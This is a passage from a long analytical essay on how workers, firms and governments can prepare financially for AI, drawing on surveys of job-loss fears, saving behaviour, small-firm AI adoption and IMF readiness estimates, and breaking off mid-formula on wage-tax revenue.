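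He starts from the claim that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. Talented people are rare, hard to identify, and often unwilling to sell their time to the highest bidder. AI removes these obstacles, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run as many copies of the best system as they like. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and people without money would lose their main way of getting it. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without needing a founder with an idea.

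Rudolf thinks governments would also have less reason to help. For two centuries, a strong country has needed educated and reasonably contented workers, and that need would disappear. He adds that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful political choice. People might live comfortably on a basic income, but their rank would depend on what they or their parents had owned before AI arrived.

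Alexander summarises the argument and answers it in Astral Codex Ten. He fills in one step of the argument, that everyone would have equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, leaving the distribution of wealth about the same. He then gives eight reasons for doubt, some of them highly speculative. AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless. People might live in virtual worlds where wealth buys little that matters. Large families might divide up the great fortunes, though Alexander doesn't expect this to change much, because some of the rich would keep theirs whole.

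Taxation is the reason he finds "pretty likely" to matter. Voters tolerate great fortunes partly because they believe capitalism makes the economy grow, and they may be less tolerant of immortal owners who do no work. For fortunes to shrink relative to the economy, taxes need only bring the return on wealth, r, below the economy's growth rate, g, a comparison that comes from the economist Thomas Piketty. Suppose the economy grows 10 percent a year and a fortune grows 8 percent after tax. Even if its owner spends nothing, the fortune's share of the economy falls to 58 percent of its original size after 30 years and to 16 percent after a century. The owner's advantage would not be permanent, but it could easily last beyond the lifetimes of everyone who had failed to prepare.

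Alexander also points out that saving would still matter. If returns were extremely high, say 1,000-fold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while friends who spent all of theirs would still have $50,000 a year. Inequality would be as large as ever, but who was rich would depend partly on choices people made after AI arrived.

Owning capital protects only people who have money left over after living expenses. Even if everyone gets the same return, their wealth stays in proportion only if they also save the same fraction of what they earn. Suppose capital returns 30 percent a year, nobody earns wages, and everyone needs $30,000 a year to live on. Someone with $1 million earns $300,000 and ends the year 27 percent richer. Someone with $10,000 earns $3,000 and runs out of money within months. Without a basic income, early differences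 in wealth would grow, which is worse than the frozen ranking Rudolf describes. With a basic income large enough to save from, the differences could narrow.

The two writers mainly disagree about politics, and neither has much evidence about what voters would do if hardly anyone earned a wage. Rudolf's historical examples of levelling come from societies that needed workers. The good outcome he pictures, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", is a partial counterexample, because Norway shared out its oil wealth peacefully, through heavy taxes on the oil companies and a large public fund. But its government had claimed the seabed in 1963, before anyone found oil there, so it had no oil fortunes to take away. A government that tried to do the same with AI in 2027 would face companies already worth trillions of dollars and millions of people who had bought the shares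 to protect themselves.

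## Do people who fear losing their jobs to AI prepare?

Few people will save more, take a course or buy shares because of AI unless they think it threatens their own job. Researchers have recently begun asking workers how worried they are, and a few have also asked what those who are worried do about it.

### What workers expect

American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). Its survey covered 25,146 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. The average was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not, though the non-users answered this question only in the last wave.

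Most people are much less worried than these averages suggest. Fifty-three percent of non-users and 40 percent of users put the chance below 5 percent, while one user in ten put it above 50 percent. Some of the high answers are hard to take literally. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers gave themselves a 13 percent chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, or about 24 percent over two years if the risk stays the same. Together, the two surveys would imply that AI would cause most job losses.

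In *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) asked Americans how strongly they agreed that they were worried about losing their own job to AI. The share who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale rose from 5 percent in December 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later. But 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry, so a lot of people expect AI to eliminate jobs in their industry but not their own.

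### Whether events bear the fears out

Hartley and colleagues also compared job postings and layoffs in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no statistically significant effect on either. Postings were 2.7 percent lower where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, but the margin of error runs from about 8 percent lower to slightly higher.

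The estimates for layoffs can't rule out a rise of up to a third. About 1.1 percent of workers go from a job into unemployment each month, and the increase could be as large as 0.37 percentage points. The data on postings also stop in February 2025, and one check, using exposure scores from Anthropic, did find a large drop of 11 percent. Hartley and colleagues give that check little weight because the scores depend on how much people already use AI, and firms that are cutting staff anyway may push their remaining workers to use it.

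The workers were forecasting the next two years, so a calm 2025 doesn't prove them wrong. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether people are seeing displacement early or misreading their own experience with the tools.

### Learning the risk by using the tools

Their explanation for the fear is that people discover what AI can do by working with it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers who used AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 percentage points higher. The less fearful users were more likely than the more fearful to use AI for writing (49 percent versus 34 percent) and less likely to use it for programming (13 percent versus 17 percent). This is probably because programmers see AI do the main part of their job when it writes working code, while people who get help with a first draft see it as a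 useful assistant.

This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since people who are already worried may practise more with AI to keep up. Bracha and colleagues also found that use doesn't always lead to fear. Among workers with some contact with AI, about 21 percent of those who were neutral on whether it had made them more productive feared for their jobs, compared with about 6 percent of those who strongly agreed and about 6 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

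If people do learn this way, better-paid workers get the warning first. In December 2024, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37 percent of those with only a bachelor's degree and about 20 percent of those with less education. Use also rose with income, from about 20 percent among people earning under $50,000 to nearly 50 percent among those earning over $200,000. Office and administrative staff, who include the clerks and secretaries Manning and Aguirre class as most vulnerable, used AI less than their exposure would predict, perhaps partly because of workplace rules. In 2025, fewer than a quarter of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used generative AI at work, compared with about 40 percent or more in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia.

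Low-paid workers are not necessarily complacent, though. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes an earlier survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries. It found that 30 percent feared losing their job to technology in general, and that people on lower incomes were more likely to worry. Using a chatbot at work is evidently not the only thing that makes people fear for their jobs, but a general worry about technology is a poor guide to whether or when they will lose them.

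### What worried workers do with their money

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), a Boston Fed study, found that workers worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year. The comparison adjusts for income, age, education, occupation and recent saving. Economists would instead expect people who fear a layoff to save more while they still have a salary, which they call precautionary saving. The study used the same two surveys as Bracha and colleagues, in which the proportion of workers expecting to save a lower share rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025.

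Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than unworried younger workers to expect to save less. The link between worry and expecting to save less was also concentrated among men, and worried women were no more likely than unworried women to expect this.

The cost of living affected people's saving plans even more than worry about AI did. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these workers, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share of their income, compared with 11 percent of the rest. In the full analysis, compared with people who had neither problem, those who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. For people with both problems, the effect was nearly twice as large.

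These numbers come from few people. Only 116 of the 1,356 workers in the two surveys were worried about AI, and about 44 of those were over 45. Having used AI at work seemed to soften the effect for older workers, but Chapleau and colleagues urge caution about this finding because some of the groups were small.

The surveys also recorded what people expected but not what they later did, and expecting to save less can mean several things. A worker who thinks they will be laid off in March will expect to save less that year because their pay will stop. Chapleau and colleagues also suggest that worried workers may already have been in financial trouble. And the question treated investing as separate from saving. A worker who moved $300 a month from a bank account into an index fund because of AI could have answered that they would save less, even though they would be preparing by the previous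 section's reasoning about capital.

### Places where fear goes with more saving

By contrast, *Threats of AI?*, a Luxembourg survey by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that workers who saw more risk to their jobs from AI and other advanced technologies saved more. The study measured saving by contributions to voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from workers in groups that usually have less stable jobs.

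Fearful people may differ from others in ways that also affect their saving, such as being more cautious in general. To address this, Lee and colleagues used instrumental variables. They relied on something that changes how threatened workers feel, assumed it has no other connection to their saving, and used only the part of the fear it explains. Their result is reliable only if that assumption holds, but the Boston study has no comparable safeguard.

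Both studies may be right, since they measure different kinds of saving in very different places. Unemployment insurance in Luxembourg replaces about 80 percent of previous pay, so workers there need less cash for a layoff and can put spare money towards old age. But pension plans usually don't allow withdrawals for decades, so these contributions would do little for someone out of work for six months.

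Danish evidence on unemployment in general fits the Luxembourg result. *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) finds that people who expect a higher risk of losing their job hold more liquid savings and are more likely to join an unemployment insurance fund, which is voluntary in Denmark. Many of them overestimate the risk, but their expectations still help predict who will become unemployed.

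A newer study by the economist Ida Maria Hartmann, described on the same page, linked survey answers from more than 11,000 people to official records. When a colleague, relative or former classmate lost a job, people thought their own risk was higher and acted more cautiously. This is a sensible way to judge the risk of ordinary layoffs, but it would work badly for AI if companies held back their job cuts until a downturn, as Goldman Sachs expects, because workers would see the first layoffs among people they know only shortly before losing their own jobs.

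*Worker Preparedness Across the Marshallian Runs* (Caplin, Leth-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of Danish data to measure preparation directly, counting savings, plans for finding other work and intentions to retrain. Early results suggest that misjudging one's own risk is a major source of vulnerability.

### Skills and changes of career

Workers seem more willing to think about new skills than to save. In the 16-country survey, people who felt more at risk from technology were more willing to retrain. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that among online freelancers in Kenya, over 92 percent strongly agreed that AI skills were essential to keeping their work, and 79 percent were confident that they could move to something else if AI took over part of it. About half of their written answers on what help they needed were requests for practical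 guidance on using AI in writing, design and planning. Such guidance would help freelancers whose work is changing much more than those whose clients no longer need a writer.

According to the insurer Vita, more than a third of young people in Switzerland are considering changing careers because of AI, compared with fewer than one in ten people over 50. The surveys asked about willingness, which is easy to express, and none of these researchers counted how many people enrolled in a course.

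### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

If people don't prepare because they think AI is far off, then shorter forecasts should change how they respond. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) describes a test of this by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth was given no date. All participants then estimated when they would lose their jobs to AI, rated their worry, and gave their views on universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

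Shorter timelines generally did not change people's worry or their support for any of the policies. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern modestly, but of the individual dates, only 2060 produced a significant increase. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025), but they did not test that explanation.

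A few paragraphs of text are a weak treatment, and the experiment did not measure saving or training. AI has also improved a lot since March 2024, so a 2030 date would probably sound more believable today. Even so, the experiment suggests that a warning may have no effect if people don't believe it, however urgent it is.

### People who stop saving on purpose

A few people who take AI very seriously have responded by saving less or by questioning how much to save. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has not paid into his 401(k) for about ten years, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. He is not concerned about job losses, and said, "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy."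 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has less money each year than the year before, according to Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese translation of an older Business Insider article. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who also left OpenAI, told followers he wondered how much to save for retirement when humanity might not make it that far.

Others expect to survive but think saving will not matter. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make retirement saving unnecessary within a decade or two because there will be so much of everything. Schrager (2026) replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, and she keeps her own money in an index fund. In Maresca's model, Musk's advice makes sense if a household's wealth hardly affects its later claim on AI labour (λ close to 0), but could be ruinous if wealth affects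 that claim strongly (λ of 1 or more).

Some people who avoid retirement accounts are preparing rather than giving up. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said he stayed out of his 401(k) because he wanted money he could reach in a catastrophe. The same article describes the family of Anton Korinek, the economist who later helped organise the statement urging society to prepare. They were taking an extra, expensive holiday and not saving for their two children's college fees, because they expected AI to be smarter than most people by the time the children reached college age.

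Even a grim forecast is rarely a reason to save nothing. Suppose someone has $100,000 to divide between now and later, and each extra dollar is worth less the more they already have to spend (logarithmic utility, in economists' terms). If p is the chance that money will be any use later, the best amount to save is:

$100,000 × p ÷ (1 + p)

They should save $50,000 if the money is certain to be useful, about $33,000 if the chance is 50 percent, and about $17,000 if it is 20 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) made the same point, arguing that someone who sees an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent. Someone who saved heavily earlier in life may already have enough for that.

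### Money, belief and futility

None of these researchers asked workers why they weren't preparing, so the evidence on their reasons is indirect. Among people who are worried, lack of money looks like the main reason. Struggling with prices had a larger effect on expected saving than fear of AI did, and lower earners were more likely to expect to save less. The main evidence against this is that the 8-point gap remained after Chapleau and colleagues adjusted for income. But they recorded income only as above or below $75,000, which could easily miss the money problems of a family that earns $80,000 and has nothing left at the end of the month.

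Most of the other workers, who are the large majority, probably don't prepare because they doubt AI will take their jobs. A person who puts the risk below 5 percent has little reason to spend a year retraining, and may well be right. They have much less reason to go without an emergency fund, since workers see a 13 percent chance each year of losing a job for any reason. Disbelief can't explain the Boston result, in which the people who feared AI expected to save less.

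Few people seem to believe that saving for retirement is pointless, and the known cases are mostly people who work on AI. Milder doubts about whether training is worthwhile may be common. A 58-year-old clerk may be convinced that AI will take their job and still see no point in a two-year course so close to retirement.

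## Which firms can afford to adapt?

Workers who cannot afford to retrain may still learn new skills if their employer pays, so their prospects depend partly on how well their firm can prepare. A firm needs money and staff time to reorganise its work around AI, and it has to commit both without knowing how fast the technology will improve.

### Large firms use AI more

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any part of their work. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20 percent among firms with four or fewer. Use grew over those months among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. By October the share averaged 40.7 percent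 among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Because large firms employ so many people, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra questions that the Bureau added to its survey that winter. They found that 18 percent of firms used AI, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Fewer than 1 percent of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms provide 56 percent of jobs (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

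Other sources give far higher figures. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives in November 2025, firms that used AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. Allen attributes most of the difference to the surveys reaching different firms, and suggests that people answering the Census Bureau may count only substantial uses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but its data appear to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are probably not typical.

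In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 17.4 percent of small firms (10 to 49 employees) and 52.0 percent of large firms used AI in 2025 (OECD 2026). In 2023, the shares were 7.1 percent and about 30 percent, according to *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, an OECD paper (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin 2026). The gap grew from 23.4 to 34.6 percentage points in two years.

Large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small firms to use AI in 2023 and three times as likely in 2025, so by this measure small firms are catching up. But small firms' AI use in 2025 was still far below that of large firms in 2023, which puts them more than two years behind. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a US agency that represents small businesses, estimated in *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that they were about a year behind and catching up, but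 its estimate relied on an older, narrower Census question.

AI use varies with a firm's age and ownership as well as its size. In the euro area, young firms, listed companies and firms with venture capital use AI most, while family-owned and single-owner businesses often use little or none, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

### Is money the obstacle?

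AI tools are now cheap enough that their price is rarely the main problem. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments by 4.6 million small firms with accounts at the bank. Firms typically started at about $50 a month if they first paid for AI in 2019, and about $20 if they began in 2024. By the end of 2025, 17.7 percent of the firms had paid for an AI service at some point, up from 5.2 percent in 2023.

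Having employees mattered more than having a high revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Firms with employees that had paid for AI | Firms without employees that had paid for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 or less | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| More than $250,000 | 25.8% | 19.0% |

JPMorganChase suggests that people who run every part of a business alone lack the time and skills to use AI. Part of the gap may arise simply because a firm with more people is more likely to have someone who wants a subscription. The data also leave out free tools, which people working alone may well prefer.

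Firms that don't use AI mostly say it doesn't suit their work. Smith's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) found that among the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63 percent said it was not applicable to them, 22 percent said they knew too little about it, and only 7 percent said it was too expensive. The state's results are close to the national ones. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also found that the most common reasons for not using AI were seeing no need for it and lacking the skills to use it.

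Some of these firms are surely right. A two-person roofing company may have little use for a chatbot. Others may not have looked into it, and firms that have looked into it give different answers. Eurostat figures in BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* show that 11.1 percent of EU firms with at least ten workers considered AI in 2025 and did not use it. About 70 percent of those firms cited a lack of expertise.

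Costs come up more often in the OECD survey that Bianchini and colleagues ran in late 2025 and early 2026, which reached 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten. Asked about obstacles to using digital tools of any kind, not just AI, 39 percent of firms named maintenance costs, 38 percent lack of time for training, and 37 percent the cost of hardware. About two-thirds of the firms were Japanese, and nearly all were already comfortable doing business online, so the results do not represent small firms in general.

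### What a subscription leaves out

Even in this unusually digital group, most firms have only begun to use AI. Bianchini and colleagues found that 61 percent used it, but they classed 76 percent of the users as "novices", firms that use standard tools for isolated tasks. Only 3.6 percent used customised AI or AI agents across most of the business.

Firms that use AI more widely report larger benefits. Among the Japanese firms, 23 percent of those using AI throughout the business said it had transformed how they worked, compared with 2 percent of those using it for isolated tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially. These are correlations, and well-run firms may be more likely both to use AI widely and to perform well.

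Getting past the beginner stage takes staff time, which can cost much more than the software. Suppose a firm buys its ten employees $25-a-month subscriptions, for $3,000 a year. If each employee spends two hours a week for six months learning the tools and reorganising their work, that time costs $20,800 at $40 an hour. Cleaning up the firm's data or hiring a specialist would cost extra. Few firms seem to be making this investment. In North Carolina, 63 percent of businesses using AI had changed nothing in their operations to support it, 16 percent had trained staff, and 1 percent had hired anyone.

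Results can also get worse before they improve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* examined manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that those adopting AI in production lost productivity and profit at first and gained later. (*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) covers factory systems, which disrupt work much more than a chatbot does.)

Many of these costs are about the same for firms of any size. A $60,000 project to reorganise customer records costs $6,000 per employee in a firm of ten and $60 in a firm of 1,000. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model an economy in which using AI carries fixed costs like these. They find that industries become more concentrated at some stages of AI's spread and less at others, so an early advantage for large firms may not last. The Japanese answers are also somewhat encouraging for small firms,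 since about a third of self-employed people and firms with fewer than ten employees reported significant or transformational effects from AI, compared with 22 percent of medium-sized firms.

### How a firm can hedge

A firm that reorganises too early may pay for tools that soon become obsolete, and one that waits may lose customers. Cash helps with both problems, because it covers the initial losses of a reorganisation and lets a firm that has waited reorganise quickly.

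Short contracts limit the cost of choosing the wrong tool. Suppose a supplier charges $1,000 a month on a three-year contract or $1,300 on a monthly one. If a better product appears after a year, a firm on the monthly contract has paid $15,600 and can leave, while a firm on the three-year contract must pay $36,000 in total. The long contract is cheaper only if the firm keeps the tool for at least 28 months. Firms can keep staffing flexible too, by using contractors or not replacing staff who leave, but this passes the risk on to workers.

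A firm can run a small trial, or pilot, to see whether a use of AI works before committing to it. Suppose a pilot costs $20,000 and has a one in five chance of producing something worth $150,000. The pilot is a good bet, since it returns $30,000 on average, but a firm that can afford only one has a four in five chance of losing its $20,000. A firm that runs ten independent pilots has an 89 percent chance of at least one success, and will have two on average. The same pilot is also worth more to a large firm, which can use a success in more offices.

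Retraining current staff is a hedge because it helps whether AI improves slowly or quickly. If AI improves slowly, the firm still has people who know its business, and if it improves quickly, they can check its work and move to new tasks. Small firms again struggle to find the time, since a ten-person office that sends one employee on a course loses a tenth of its staff for the duration.

Few firms are preparing for anything drastic. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

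### Preparing for automation that does not arrive

Firms can also act too early by no longer hiring and training juniors for work they expect AI to do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Price (2026) points out in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that the advice looks premature a decade later. An American who started medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would have finished training in about 2025 or 2026, so if students had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now be short of new radiologists and would need years to train more.

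Price, of the research organisation RAND, warns that training for essential jobs could collapse if employers and governments assume automation is imminent, or if students decide these careers have no future. His example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people learn but many government systems still use. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to bring COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Price acknowledges that replacing the old systems in time would also have avoided the problem.

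A single firm has good reason to make this mistake, because it saves money at once if it stops training juniors and can hope to recruit experienced people from other firms later. If every firm does this, there will be nobody to recruit. Competition can also push firms to automate faster than is good for their customers and workers.

Price proposes public programmes to keep a reserve of people who can do critical work. Someone would have to pay for training that might prove useless. A student who starts medical school in 2026 to become a radiologist would finish training around 2035, after Dwarkesh Patel's date for expert-level AI and before Ege Erdil's for full automation. Students are unlikely to take that risk without some guarantee.

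*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisory firms, offers some evidence on how employers react when they learn that AI could do more of their staff's work than they thought. Half of the firms had nine employees or fewer. The firms first guessed what share of the core tasks in four jobs a computer could already do. A randomly chosen three-quarters of them then saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which ranged from 57 percent for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks. Most had guessed too low, and 89 percent had done so for auditors.

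Firms that saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points. The new information raised their forecasts of revenue growth by 1.6 points and of profit growth by 2.6 points, but of wage growth by only 0.3 points. It did not detectably change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and Brüll and colleagues found no change in the vacancies the firms advertised. The share planning to train staff rose by about 5 points, from an already high 76 percent.

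This suggests that employers do not rush to cut jobs when they hear that software could do the work, but tax advice is an unusual business. Clerks are scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023, and clients like to deal with a person. The government also fixes many fees, so firms gain from higher productivity mainly by serving more clients. A firm with plenty of applicants and no new customers might well make cuts. Firms that already used AI regularly responded by planning fewer dismissals and less hiring. The reduced hiring plans resemble the slowdown in hiring of young Americans for jobs exposed to AI.

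### What this means for employees of weak firms

Employees of a firm that uses little AI are less likely to lose work to their own employer's software, but the firm may lose customers to competitors that use AI well. If it closes, they all lose their jobs at once. It is too early to say how often this will happen.

Workers at strong firms face a different risk, that their employer will adapt to AI and cut jobs as a result. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more parts of the business, and invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts because of AI, although only 2 percent of firms reported any. Employees of a large firm may have a better chance of moving to another department or getting severance pay. They also tend to get more warning, because American law generally requires only employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice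 of a mass layoff or plant closing.

About 27 percent of American employees work for firms with fewer than 50 people. If their employer offers no training, some practise with a free tool or a $20 subscription. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of the firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, while only 18 percent of the firms used it in a business function. Practising on their own might make workers easier to hire, but it will not save a firm that is losing its customers.

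### What public help has achieved

Bianchini and colleagues found that 16.5 percent of the small firms in the OECD survey had benefited from a government programme to help them go digital. Among the rest, 65 percent did not know that such programmes existed, although all 12 countries had them. Another 21 percent knew about them but saw no need to apply, and 13 percent found the application too complicated.

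Firms receive financial support more often than training. In Greece, 27 percent of firms had received financial support, compared with 13 percent in Korea and 10 percent in Japan, but fewer than 5 percent in each country had received government-supported training. Although 64 percent of firms said direct financial aid would help them most, the Japanese results suggest that training deserves more attention. Firms that used structured courses or taught each other were more digitally advanced, while those that relied on internet searches or advice from friends showed no clear advantage. This may be because firms that are already more advanced are more likely to organise training.

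The survey counted the firms that received help but did not measure whether it made them more productive or kept them in business, so there is little evidence that these programmes work. A subsidy for AI subscriptions would probably achieve little, since few American firms that avoid AI cite its price as a reason. Paying for part of employees' time while they learn to use AI, or for an adviser to work out where it would be useful, would address obstacles that firms cite more often.

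## Which governments can afford to prepare?

Workers and small firms that cannot prepare on their own need a government that can help them, and not every government can. That depends on whether the country can gain from AI and whether its government can pay for a wave of job losses, and some countries can do only one of these. Gaining from AI depends on good networks, skilled workers, sound institutions and access to computing power. Paying for job losses depends on a tax base that survives them, room to borrow, reserves, and a benefit system that gets money to people quickly.

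### Readiness to gain from AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on its AI Preparedness Index. The score gives equal weight to four things: a country's digital networks, the skills of its workers and its labour market policies, its capacity to innovate and trade, and its legal and ethical rules. The data come from official statistics and opinion surveys, so a country's reputation has some influence on its score.

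Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, use the index in an IMF model of the world economy. They start from an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and scale it for every other one:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure here is the share of workers whose occupations are more exposed to AI than the median occupation. Access is 1 for a country that can get chips, data and models freely, and below 1 for one that can't.

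In industries that mostly serve their own country, such as schools, hospitals and shops, the United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and 0.67 for exposure, while low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness and 0.47 for exposure. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so the same technology raises productivity in these industries about a third as much in a low-income country. Most of that difference comes from preparedness.

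The table shows the average scores and how much AI adds to GDP after ten years if it raises American productivity by 4.3 percent (fast) or 1.5 percent (slow) over that time.

| Country group | Preparedness | GDP gain (fast) | GDP gain (slow) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
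| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia and others | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

According to the paper's summary, advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries. The gap in the ten-year results is slightly smaller, with the advanced groups gaining 1.6 to 2 times as much as the low-income group. They gain more than twice as much only when compared with a leftover group of mostly poor countries, which gains 2.2 percent.

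Cerutti and colleagues also test what happens if emerging and low-income countries match their best-prepared peers. Emerging Asia's preparedness score would rise from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63, and the other emerging group's to Chile's 0.59. If their GDP gains rose in proportion, both groups would gain about 3.8 percent, still less than the EU. In another test, export restrictions halve the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries other than China. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries.

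The ranking is more useful than the amounts. These gains are tiny compared with the extra third of GDP in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's working paper. The economic model also leaves out unemployment and inequality within countries. Poorer countries might do better than the model predicts if cheap AI models spread quickly. Cerutti and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a strong AI model with less computing power than its rivals, and to Kenya, where the mobile payment system M-Pesa reached people who had never had a bank branch.

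A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, reaches similar conclusions. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) simulates 70 countries, with AI raising American productivity by 0.5 percent a year for a decade. GDP in advanced economies ends up more than two percentage points further ahead of GDP in emerging ones. If every country halved its preparedness gap with the United States, advanced economies would pull ahead by less than one point. To halve its gap, a country that scores 0.50 would have to reach roughly Malaysia's level. Laying cables might take a few years, but schools and courts improve slowly, so few countries could halve their gap by 2030.

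### Countries that live by exporting services

Poorer countries have less to lose from AI at first. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) estimates that AI puts 33 percent of jobs at risk in rich countries, 24 percent in emerging ones and 18 percent in the poorest, where more people farm or do other manual work.

A national average can hide an industry that the whole country relies on. Call centres and outsourced office work employ a small part of the Philippine workforce but bring in a large part of the foreign currency that pays for imports. Gambacorta and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is reducing this kind of work in the Philippines and India.

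Slow adoption at home does not protect these jobs, because the foreign customer decides whether to automate them. An American bank can replace a call centre in Manila as soon as the software is good enough for American callers, even if few Philippine firms use AI. The savings go to the bank and its AI supplier, while the Philippines loses the wages, the taxes on them and the dollars the work brought in.

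Manufacturing exporters may face something similar. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the IMF held in December 2025. Participants warned that robots could bring factories back to rich countries and close off the export-led route by which many poorer countries have grown. These were informed opinions, and the workshop produced no estimates. Meanwhile, some emerging economies are gaining because the AI boom has increased their exports of semiconductors and computing equipment.

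### Why wage taxes fail when states need them most

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. If AI moves income from workers to owners, that revenue shrinks relative to the economy while more people need benefits. Higher rates can't make up for it indefinitely. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a government can raise from wages:

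maximum wage-tax revenue as a share of GDP = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

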